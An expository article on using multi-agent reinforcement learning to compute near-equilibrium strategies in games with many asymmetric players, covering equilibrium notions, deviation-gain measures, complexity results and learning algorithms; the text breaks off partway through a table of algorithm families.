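# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for computing near-equilibrium strategies in games with many asymmetric players

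## What is a near-equilibrium when many players differ?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which several computer programs, called agents or players, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers can use these methods to compute equilibria. The programs play a game many thousands of times, and each shifts towards the actions that have earned it high rewards. A researcher then checks whether any player could still do better by changing its behaviour alone. If no player could gain more than a small amount, the players have reached a near-equilibrium. Researchers apply the method to card and board games, auctions and simulated economies. The hard cases are those with many players who differ from one another, such as firms, households and a tax authority.

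The vocabulary comes from game theory and reinforcement learning, which use different words for much of the same mathematics. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) includes a dictionary between them, and several of the small examples below come from that paper.

### Games, strategies and best responses

The simplest description of a game, called the normal form, consists of n players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a numerical payoff for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a general-sum game, because the payoffs need not add up to a fixed total. Poker without a house fee is zero-sum, because whatever one player wins, the others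 lose.

A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's actions. Some games cannot do without them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the same action loses to anyone who notices. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) holds one strategy for every player, and player i's expected payoff under it is

uᵢ(σ) = Σₐ σ₁(a₁) · σ₂(a₂) · … · σₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a)

where the sum runs over every combination of actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The probabilities multiply because the players randomise independently, each with its own dice. (If they may react to a shared signal, the result is a looser notion, the correlated equilibrium.) Garrido-Merchán works through a case from the prisoner's dilemma in which the first player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The four outcomes then have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375, and the expected payoffs come to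 1.375 and 2.625.

A best response for player i is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff while the strategies of all the other players, written σ₋ᵢ, stay fixed. Since uᵢ is linear in player i's own probabilities, at least one best response is always a single action played with certainty, so it can be found by comparing the player's actions one at a time. In the example, defecting for certain would give the first player 5 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 2, which is 0.625 more than it gets now. The second player could raise its payoff from 2.625 to 3 by also defecting for certain.

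A profile σ* is a Nash equilibrium if every player is already playing a best response:

uᵢ(σ*) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′

The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect, though both would be better off if both cooperated. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be a good outcome. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. The proof maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles that are best responses to it. This set is always convex and varies with the profile in a suitably continuous way, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile lies in its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof does not give a method for finding one.

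### Settling for almost

The gap between what a player gets and what its best response would get is its deviation gain:

gᵢ(σ) = max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ), with the maximum taken over σᵢ′

At a Nash equilibrium every gᵢ is zero. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no gᵢ exceeds ε. In their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) trace a practical reason for this relaxation to Nash. With more than two players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a computer cannot store exactly. Exact search also takes a great deal of computation, and theoretical results suggest that a fast general method is unlikely.

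Whether a given ε is small depends on the scale of the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán points out that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of at least 2. A gain of 2 from defecting is large in that game, where payoffs run from 0 to 5, but it would be negligible in a game with payoffs in the thousands.

A profile with a small ε can also be far from any true equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give a two-player game in which the row player chooses A or B and the column player chooses C or D. Both players get 100 at (A, C), 0 at (A, D), and 1 at (B, D). At (B, C), the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 2. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C). But (B, D) is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1, because the row player would lose by switching and the column player would gain only 1. This would still be true if the 100s were a million. So "near" in near-equilibrium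 means that no player can gain much by switching alone, and the players' strategies and payoffs may still be far from those of an equilibrium.

### One number for many gains

With n players there are n deviation gains, and papers usually reduce them to one number by taking the maximum, the sum or the average. If three players have gains of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the maximum is 0.30, the sum is 0.33 and the average is 0.11. The profile therefore looks much closer to equilibrium to a reader who sees only the average than to one who sees only the maximum.

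The maximum is the ε in the definition, and the sum, or total gap, is usually called NashConv. If any of the three measures is zero, so are the others, so the choice among them doesn't matter for an exact equilibrium. Otherwise the choice matters, and it matters more as players are added. Fan and Farina (2026) state in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the largest gain can be as much as n times the average in a game with n players. This happens when one player has all the gain. With 100 players and payoffs between 0 and 1, an average gain of 0.01, or a sum of 1, is possible both when one player could go from the worst possible payoff to the best and when every player could gain 0.01.

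Papers use these names inconsistently, so the only safe way to tell which figure a paper reports is to check its formula. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses "exploitability" for the maximum, while Fan and Farina use it for the average. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) and *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used games research library, also use it for the average. The word comes from two-player zero-sum games, where it measures how much a strategy gives away to a perfect opponent. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, name their measure "average deviation incentive" but leave out the division by n for simplicity, so their formula gives the sum. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical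 Game Theoretic Analysis*, call a single player's gain its "regret", a word that elsewhere means how much better a player would have done in hindsight with one fixed action.

### Players who differ

In a symmetric game, all players have the same actions, and payoffs depend on what is played, not on who plays it. The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric because swapping the two players leaves the payoff table unchanged. Wellman and colleagues give Bach or Stravinsky as an example of an asymmetric game. Two friends each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. One gets 3 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, and the other gets the reverse. This asymmetry is mild, because renaming the actions "my favourite" and "my friend's favourite" makes the game symmetric. Renaming actions cannot do this for a game between a firm that sets prices and a household that decides how much to buy.

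Most large games of interest lie between full symmetry and full asymmetry. Wellman and colleagues call a game role-symmetric if its players fall into groups and are interchangeable within each group. In practice, the members of a group often share a role but differ in detail, as firms with different costs do, and such a group is here called a type.

Differences among players also make the summaries above harder to interpret. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, since that player's preferences are the same, but it makes the player's deviation gain ten times larger, which can change the maximum, sum and average. When a firm's payoff is in dollars and a household's is in some unit of satisfaction, the total gap adds quantities with no common unit. Reporting each type's gain relative to its own payoff scale would be more informative.

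### The size of the table

For a small game, a solver can work from a table of every payoff. With n players and m actions each, there are mⁿ combinations of actions, and each needs a payoff for every player, so the table has n·mⁿ entries. It grows exponentially with n, which makes this approach impractical for many players. In a grid-world task that Albrecht and colleagues use, where robots with six actions each collect items, going from three robots to five raises the number of combinations from 216 to 7,776.

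Gemp and colleagues worked on games with up to seven players and 21 actions, which was large for 2021. Their largest game came from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Its "actions" were 21 existing Diplomacy programs, and each player picked one to play on its behalf. That gives 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations and 7 × 21⁷, or about 12.6 billion, payoffs. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 50 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible. Computing them is harder, because each combination needs at least one simulated game. At one second per game, that would take 57 years of computing.

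How much of this is necessary depends on how similar the players are. The counts below are for seven players with 21 actions each.

| Structure of the game | Payoffs to store |
|---|---|
| No structure: all seven players differ | 12.6 billion |
| Two groups, of three and four interchangeable players | 117 million |
| Fully symmetric | 4.8 million |
| All players differ, but each payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs | 18,522 |

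In the symmetric case, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the other six chose each action, so a single table of 21 × 230,230 payoffs covers all players. Asymmetry makes the payoff table about 2,600 times larger here. The last row is a polymatrix game, with n(n − 1)m² payoffs. Few real games have exactly that form, but it can serve as an approximation.

With larger action sets, the full payoff table becomes too large to compute. Gemp and colleagues give the example of the StarCraft project AlphaStar, whose final step, solving a two-player game with 888 actions, took seconds. A seven-player game with 888 actions per player would have about 3 × 10²¹ payoffs, and they estimate that solving it naively would take longer than the age of the universe.

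### Learning from sampled play

An algorithm can estimate what an action is worth against the others' current strategies without the whole payoff table. It plays the action repeatedly while the others draw their actions from their strategies, then averages the payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of that average after k plays is at most 0.5/√k. Ten thousand plays bring it down to 0.005, whether the table has a hundred entries or 12.6 billion. Doing this for all 21 actions of all seven players takes 1.47 million plays, less than a thousandth of the number of action combinations. The estimates hold only for the current profile, so the players must sample again once their strategies change. The highest of 21 noisy averages also tends to overstate the value of its action, which is one of several difficulties in measuring gains in large games. The method requires only a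 simulator, so nobody has to write down the payoffs or know a formula for them.

Sampling becomes even more attractive when a game unfolds over time. The standard model of such a game is the Markov game, or stochastic game. At each step, the game is in some state, all players choose actions, and each player receives a reward. The state and the players' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. In a simulated economy, the state might include everyone's savings and the current prices. A player's payoff is the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Its strategy is a policy, a rule that maps what the player observes to probabilities over its actions. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. Best response, deviation gain and ε-Nash equilibrium are defined as before, with policies in place of strategies. With one player, a Markov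 game is a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning.

Even a toy sequential game can be too large to write out as a payoff table. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and there is a single round of betting. With a five-card deck, by Ganzfried's count, a player has 20 situations to plan for, each with two possible actions. Each player therefore has 2²⁰ (about a million) deterministic policies, and the table has 3.5 × 10¹⁸ payoffs. Good solvers use a far more compact description of the game, but the best exact method that Ganzfried cites, which solves the four-card version in 1.1 seconds, had not solved the five-card version after eight hours.

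Reinforcement learning sidesteps the table by improving a policy from experience. In the variety called policy gradient, the program plays an episode with its current policy, whose adjustable numbers are θ, and then updates them. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest rule:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a it took in state s, G is the total reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. The update moves θ in that direction in proportion to G, or in the opposite direction if G is negative. Practical versions replace G with the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average in that state. Fan and Farina give the same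 rule for one player among several. The sum covers only that player's moves, and the other players' choices enter only through the rewards. The update doesn't require a list of joint actions or the other players' payoffs, so it applies equally well to players with different actions and aims.

If the other players' strategies are fixed, a learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. Albrecht and colleagues derive a test from this, which takes each player in turn, freezes the rest, trains a best response and measures how much the player gains. Garrido-Merchán similarly describes a Nash equilibrium as a point where n separate loops of policy improvement have all stopped. During training, however, all the players' strategies keep changing. The usual arrangement is self-play, in which a player's opponents are copies of itself or are learning alongside it. Albrecht and colleagues note that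 training a single policy against itself requires the players to have symmetrical roles, whereas separate policies that learn together can differ in every respect. Either way, the best response keeps changing during training. This causes trouble even in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, and learners limited to deterministic policies cycle through the game's four outcomes for as long as training lasts.

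## What does self-play converge to when there are more than two players?

The learners in matching pennies never settle, but their average play matches the equilibrium, since each player shows heads half the time over one cycle through the four outcomes. This convergence of the average follows from a general theorem about two-player zero-sum games that does not extend to most other games.

### Regret in two-player zero-sum games

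The theorem concerns regret, measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. If the players use the strategy profile σᵗ in round t, player i's average regret after T rounds is

Rᵢ = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(σᵗ)

A learning rule is "no-regret" if its average regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the other players do. One such rule, Hedge, plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η·G), where G is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η sets the speed of learning. With 21 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned Hedge has an average regret of at most about 0.012 after 10,000 rounds, even against adversarial opponents.

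Now let two such learners play a zero-sum game in which the row player receives u(x, y) and the column player receives −u(x, y). Suppose that each has average regret of at most ε. Write v for the row player's average payoff, and x̄ and ȳ for the two players' average strategies. Since u is linear in y, a fixed strategy x would have earned the row player u(x, ȳ) on average against the column player's changing strategies. The row player's low regret therefore means that

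maxₓ u(x, ȳ) ≤ v + ε

and the column player's low regret means that

min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ v − ε

Subtracting one line from the other gives

maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε

The left-hand side is the total gap of the profile (x̄, ȳ), because u(x̄, ȳ) enters the two players' deviation gains with opposite signs and cancels. So the average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers only the averages, and the strategies in any single round can be far from equilibrium. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which no-regret learners cycle or behave chaotically even in zero-sum games.

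### The weaker guarantee that holds everywhere

The derivation requires that the players' payoffs sum to zero and that a deviating player's average payoff depend only on its opponent's average strategy. Two-player general-sum games do not meet the first condition. With three or more players, the second can fail too, because a player's payoff may depend on what two others do at the same time, and their separate average strategies do not show which actions they played together.

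In every game, however, no-regret learners approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE. This is a joint distribution μ over combinations of actions that no player gains by leaving for a fixed action chosen in advance. It is an ε-CCE if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)] + ε, with a drawn from μ

Learners approach a CCE as their average regret falls. Let μ be the distribution of play obtained by picking one of the T rounds uniformly at random and drawing every player's action from that round's strategies. Player i's gain from always playing b, while the others' actions still come from μ, is its average regret for not having played b. If every player's average regret is at most ε, μ is therefore an ε-CCE by definition. A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the players randomise independently, so the set of CCEs contains all the Nash equilibria and usually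 much more.

The game Battle of the Sexes shows the difference. Two friends each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose they both see the toss of a fair coin and go to Bach together on heads and to Stravinsky together on tails. Each then gets 1.5 on average. If one friend followed the coin and the other ignored it, the one ignoring it would average 1 by always going to their favourite concert and 0.5 by always going to the other. Neither friend gains by always choosing the same concert, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

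Now take away the coin but keep the frequencies, so that each friend picks a concert at random, half and half. They meet only half the time, and each gets 0.75. Going to the favourite concert for certain would still pay 1, so each has a deviation gain of 0.25 and the total gap is 0.5. The strategies that made up an exact CCE are no equilibrium once the players use them independently. (The game has three Nash equilibria: both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, and one in which each friend picks the favourite with probability 2/3 and gets only 2/3.)

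During training, the learners' shared history can correlate their actions as a coin toss would. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe how this happens when learners react to one another's past actions. For example, two learners who end up alternating together between Bach and Stravinsky produce exactly the CCE above, and neither has any regret.

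The two-player theorem does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. For example, we can add to Battle of the Sexes a bystander who makes no choices and loses 3 whenever the friends meet. The payoffs now sum to zero and the friends' incentives are unchanged, so the game still has the CCE that stops being an equilibrium when the friends randomize independently. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game this way. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to three-player poker merely because it is zero-sum.

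### Why no learning rule is likely to do better

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer rule could find a Nash equilibrium in every game. The reasons come from a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined by a problem called End of the Line. This problem concerns an enormous network of one-way links. Every node has at most one link coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Two short programs compute the node after and the node before any given one. Given a node where a line begins, the task is to find another node where a line begins or ends. One must exist, because the line has to end somewhere. But if the nodes are all the strings of 100 bits, the line may run through 10³⁰ of them, and nobody knows a general method much better than following it.

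Nash's theorem also guarantees that an equilibrium exists without showing where. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) reports that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2009 that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when ε is exponentially small, and that Chen, Deng and Teng extended this to polynomially small ε. Such proofs turn any given network into a game whose equilibria reveal the end of a line. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack fast algorithms, but decades of searching have produced none.

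Allowing a larger ε makes an approximate equilibrium only somewhat easier to compute. With two players and a constant ε, the best known guarantee is "quasi-polynomial" running time, which is N raised to a power of the order of (log N)/ε² for N actions per player. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that power is in the hundreds. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do much better if two conjectures hold. One of them, "ETH for PPAD", states that End of the Line takes exponential time. With many players and payoffs given by a compact rule, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for a constant ε.

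ETH for PPAD is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the logic problem 3-SAT, which was disproved in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) is one paper on the consequences. The two conjectures are distinct, but a sufficiently fast 3-SAT algorithm could also solve the end-of-a-line problem, so results that assume ETH for PPAD are less secure than they were. The PPAD-hardness results do not depend on either conjecture.

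Partial symmetry among the players helps, but only up to a certain accuracy. In an anonymous game, each player has its own payoffs but cares only about how many of the others choose each action. For n players with three actions each, an existing algorithm reaches an ε of 1/n^c in polynomial time for any fixed c < 1, which includes 1/√n. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) shows that reaching an ε of 1/n takes longer than polynomial time if ETH for PPAD holds. With 100 players, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/n is 0.01.

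The results above concern algorithms that may inspect the whole game. A learning rule that adjusts strategies from round to round is also an algorithm, so the same obstacle should apply to it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, prove that rules converging to a Nash equilibrium exist for all nondegenerate games, meaning those without special coincidences among the payoffs. They conjecture that if the steps of such a rule could be computed efficiently, every PPAD problem would have a fast algorithm, and they prove this for three families of rules.

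These hardness results apply to the worst case. A particular auction or card game may be far easier than the games constructed in the proofs, and a search that ends with a small total gap has found a near-equilibrium of that game. But if PPAD is as hard as it appears, no efficient method can guarantee a near-equilibrium in every game.

### When the game has states

In a one-shot game, a CCE is easy to compute with linear programming or by letting no-regret learners play. In a Markov game, whether it is easy depends on which kinds of policies the players may use. A stationary Markov policy depends only on the current state, a nonstationary one may also depend on how many steps have passed, and a non-Markov policy may depend on the whole history.

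Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary Markov CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns, a constant discount factor and a constant ε. The proof relies on turn-taking because when only one player acts in each state, there is no second action to correlate with, so every stationary Markov CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. The result needs no further assumption when the equilibrium condition applies from every starting state. When the condition applies only on average over the starting states, the result for constant ε depends on the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

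That left open whether the hardness came only from turn-taking. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) settled this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* by studying games in which one player controls all movement between states while both players affect the rewards. A CCE in such a game can correlate the players' actions, but finding a stationary Markov one is still PPAD-complete with two players and two actions each. The problem becomes tractable in these games if the players may share one random draw before play starts that selects a stationary policy for each of them.

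| What the CCE policy may depend on | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|
| The current state | PPAD-hard, even for two players taking turns |
| The state and the step number | Polynomial time |
| The state, the step number and a shared record of training | Polynomial time |

The step number matters because it gives the game a last step. The last step is a one-shot game, so a solver can find a CCE for it, use the resulting payoffs as the value of arriving there, and move back one step at a time. A stationary policy has no last step, and its value in each state depends on the policy itself, which brings back the circularity of Nash's theorem. Nonstationary policies are larger, though. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, one has to cover about 460 steps. Most neural-network policies take in the current observation but not the step count, so they are closest to stationary policies,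 for which even a CCE is hard to compute.

### V-learning

Backward induction requires knowing the game. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for players who learn the game only by playing it. The method is meant to avoid the "curse of multiagents", their name for the growth of the table of joint actions with the number of players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions in every state. In V-learning, a player doesn't track joint actions. For each state and step, it keeps one number, V, which estimates the reward still to come. It also runs a separate no-regret learner for each state and step to choose its action. After each move, the player shifts V towards the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state, with a bonus for situations it has rarely seen. It passes the same signal to the no-regret learner as the payoff of the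 action it tried. All players do this independently.

For episodes of H steps, S states and at most A actions per player, the method finds an ε-CCE in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This expression does not include the number of players. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues needed about H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the number of joint actions, so for the ten players above, the action factor falls from ten billion to ten. In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium in the same number of episodes. In other games it finds a CCE or, with A times as many episodes, a correlated equilibrium, in which players also cannot gain by deviating after learning which action the distribution has picked for them.

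The equilibrium that V-learning finds is awkward to use, however. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, point out that it is a distribution over the whole history of learning. To play it, all players must draw the same random index into that history, so although they learn separately, they need a shared source of randomness afterwards.

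Yorulmaz and colleagues study learning when players share no random numbers and cannot see one another's policies. After T episodes of H steps each, the plain mixture of the policies played during training is within about T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a CCE. For ten-step episodes, halving that bound takes roughly 1,300 times as many episodes. In discounted games, distant steps matter little, so the algorithm can cut them off and run in quasi-polynomial time. They also prove that, if ETH for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an accurate CCE that is a mixture of only a moderate number of independent policy profiles. This limit does not apply to V-learning, because its equilibrium has a more complex form in which players draw new shared random numbers during play.

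### What ordinary independent learners reach

V-learning was designed to provide a guarantee, but most people who run self-play use simpler methods, such as policy gradients or actor-critic learning, in which a critic estimates how good each action is and an actor shifts towards the better ones. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a new notion, the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, to describe what such learners approach in any finite discounted Markov game, even if their policies never settle.

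It is a lottery over whole policy profiles. The lottery draws a stationary profile Π, and then a state in proportion to how often play under Π visits it. The players see the state but not Π. Each may follow Π, or instead choose a fixed action b for this one move, after which everyone follows Π again. The lottery is an equilibrium if, in every state that can come up, no player gains by choosing such a b:

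E[Qᵢ(s, a)] ≥ E[Qᵢ(s, (b, a₋ᵢ))]

Here Qᵢ is player i's payoff from the current joint action onwards if everyone then continues with Π, and the average is over the profiles that could be in force, given the state. In a game with one state, this is the ordinary CCE. If the lottery always draws the same profile and every state can occur, it is a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state.

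Deviations last for a single move because learners can't tell from the record of play what they would have gained by using a different policy throughout training. The game would have passed through other states, and the other players would have learned other things. The gain from changing one action and then returning to the current policies, however, depends only on the current policies. D'Andrea and Light use these gains to measure regret. For each player and state, they find the one action that would have gained the most in total over all visits to that state. They set negative totals to zero, add up the results over players and states, and divide by the number of steps. If this "adaptive Markov coarse regret" goes to zero, then, under the training schemes they study, anything the record of states and policies converges to is a Markov Bayes CCE. To drive it to zero, a learner needs low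 ordinary regret in each state and an accurate estimate of the value of the current policies.

A small investment game shows how loose the Markov Bayes CCE can be. The game has a good state, which pays each of two players 1 per step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. Investing costs a player 0.5 and, in the bad state, raises the chance of moving to the good one by a third. In the bad state, a player wants to invest only if the other invests with probability below one half. The game therefore has three exact equilibria. In two of them, one player invests and the other does not, and in the third, each invests half the time. Stationary Markov CCEs give the same investment probabilities, but Markov Bayes CCEs also allow a whole region of others. In one of these, a lottery picks one of the players with equal chance, and that player invests two thirds of the time while the other never invests.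 A player who always invested instead would gain under one outcome of the lottery exactly what it lost under the other. Each player invests a third of the time on average, but if the two did so independently, both would want to invest more.

D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard designs drive the regret to zero. One is an actor-critic method that learns continuously along a single run of the game, with the critic adjusting faster than the actor. After T steps, its regret shrinks like T^(−r) for any r below 1/(2N(d+1)+4), where N is the number of players and d is the largest number of moves that random play needs, at best, to get from one state to another. This bound is very weak for many players. With d = 1, halving it takes more than 4,000 times as many steps for two players and more than 17 trillion times as many for ten. The bound weakens because the critic must try every joint action,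 and the players hit on a given one only by chance.

The other design is a version of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient rule, in which each player keeps a fixed policy during an episode and learns only from their own payoffs. After E episodes, its regret is at most a constant times N·E^(−1/3), with further factors for the discount, the number of states and the number of actions. Halving that bound takes eight times as many episodes, however many players there are, so this result is more useful for large games. Both rates are upper bounds, and actual learning may be faster.

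The learners get closer to the stationary CCE that is hard to compute in general if the next state depends smoothly on a weighted average of everyone's actions, so that no single player has much influence on it. The players' immediate payoffs can be arbitrarily asymmetric. If all N players have equal weight, the joint behaviour recorded in training approaches a stationary Markov CCE with an error that shrinks like 1/N. One of the paper's examples is a common resource, such as a fishery, that switches between a good and a degraded condition depending on average use. With payoffs per step between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, moderate sensitivity to use and no transition less likely than 10%, the error bound is about 0.32 for ten players and 0.032 for a hundred.

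The bound depends on the most influential player. In an economy with a thousand small households and one tax authority whose decisions change the state for everybody, adding households does not make the bound small. A stationary CCE is also still a joint distribution, so it may no longer be an equilibrium once the players act independently.

### Games in which independent learning does find a Nash equilibrium

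Guarantees for Nash equilibria exist for games with special structure, such as potential games. In a potential game, when one player switches actions, a single function Φ, shared by all players, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Φ can be 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Each switch that improves a player's own payoff raises Φ, so a sequence of these switches cannot cycle. In a finite game, it must therefore end at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching alone. Many models of traffic and shared resources are potential games.

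The idea of a potential game carries over to Markov games, with whole policies in place of actions. Earlier proofs showed that independent policy-gradient learners converge to Nash equilibria in Markov potential games. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) extends this theory to games that have a potential only up to an error α. It bounds the players' average distance from equilibrium during learning when each player sees only its own results. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists two-player zero-sum Markov games as another class in which independent learners provably converge.

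Convergence to an exact equilibrium in a potential game can still be slow, because players can keep making tiny improvements for a very long time. If every switch must gain at least ε and Φ spans a range of M, there can be at most M/ε switches, so play reaches an approximate equilibrium fairly quickly. *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that even finding a combination of actions in which no player is making its worst choice is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of search problems in which every step improves something but the end may be extremely far away.

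The other important class is the constant-sum polymatrix game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. The two-player theorem holds almost unchanged here. MacQueen and Wright, building on Cai and colleagues, prove that if μ is an ε-CCE of such a game with n players, and each player independently plays its marginal strategy from μ, the result is an nε-Nash equilibrium.

The proof recovers the two properties used earlier. A player who deviates to b collects a sum of payoffs, each of which depends on one opponent. How the opponents' actions are correlated with one another therefore makes no difference, and b earns the same against μ as against the marginals, written s. Since μ is an ε-CCE, each player's best deviation earns at most ε more than that player gets under μ:

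max uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) ≤ E[uᵢ(a)] + ε

Add this up over all n players. The payoffs under μ sum to c, and so do the payoffs when everyone plays s, which gives

Σᵢ max uᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) ≤ nε + c = nε + Σᵢ uᵢ(s)

Moving the last sum to the left shows that the total gap of s is at most nε. No player's gain is negative, so none exceeds nε, and the average gain is at most ε. With n = 2, the bound nε is the 2ε of the two-player theorem. The proof fails in Battle of the Sexes with the bystander because the bystander's loss depends on whether two other players meet, which no sum of two-player games can express.

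The result holds approximately in games close to this form. If every payoff is within δ of the payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game, the marginals of an exact CCE form a 2(n+1)δ-Nash equilibrium, or 8δ for three players. MacQueen and Wright offer this as a partial explanation for why self-play has done well in multiplayer poker without a theoretical guarantee. In their experiments with Leduc poker, a small variant of the game, learning seemed to lead to a region of strategies where a constant-sum polymatrix game approximates the payoffs well. Low deviation gains do not establish how well the resulting strategies do against players from outside the training run.

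The polymatrix guarantee weakens in Markov games. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) again adds a bystander, here to any two-player turn-based game. The bystander's actions change nothing, and its payoffs make the total zero. The result is a zero-sum game made of pairwise interactions, and its stationary Markov CCEs are as hard to find as those of the original game.

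Hussain and colleagues obtain convergence in any polymatrix game by having the learners explore enough. Their players use a form of Q-learning in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the action's estimated reward and T is an exploration rate. If every player's T exceeds its number of neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour can change the reward of any of its actions, the strategies converge without averaging. They reach a quantal response equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of a game in which players also get a bonus for randomness. Because the threshold depends on the number of neighbours, a ring of a thousand players needs no more exploration than a ring of ten. In networks where every pair plays a zero-sum game, any positive T is enough.

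The exploration that makes learning converge also moves the result away from a Nash equilibrium. If T is the exploration rate, a player with two actions who picks the better one 90% of the time forgoes about 0.22·T in expected payoff. At the rate required by the general convergence condition, even a complete change in the neighbours' behaviour changes the odds between two of a player's actions by a factor of less than 7.4, so the learners converge partly because they respond only mildly to one another. Hussain and colleagues therefore lower T step by step, always for the player whose gain is largest, until learning stops converging, and keep the last stable result.

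In a team zero-sum game, two teams oppose each other, and the members of each team share a goal but cannot perfectly coordinate. With one player per team this is a two-player zero-sum game, and with a single team it is a potential game. A Nash equilibrium is easy to compute in both of these special cases, but Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that computing one in team zero-sum games is PPAD-complete, as hard as in general-sum games.

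## Which families of multi-agent learning algorithms are there, and what does each look for?

If no efficient method can guarantee a near-equilibrium in every game, a researcher has to pick one that suits the game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides self-play into traditional forms, population methods, methods that keep training a whole population, and regret minimisation. Albrecht and colleagues sort multi-agent methods by the information players have in training and in play. Sorting by information is more useful here, because a simulator holds every player's cards, savings and costs, and many methods use this information in training though the finished policies must do without it.

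| Family | What training uses | What each update changes | What the updates aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Each player's own observations, actions and rewards | The player's own policy or action values | A best response to the others' current play |
| Joint-action values (minimax-Q, Nash-Q) | The state and everyone's actions and rewards | A value for every joint action in every state | An equilibrium of the small game in each state |
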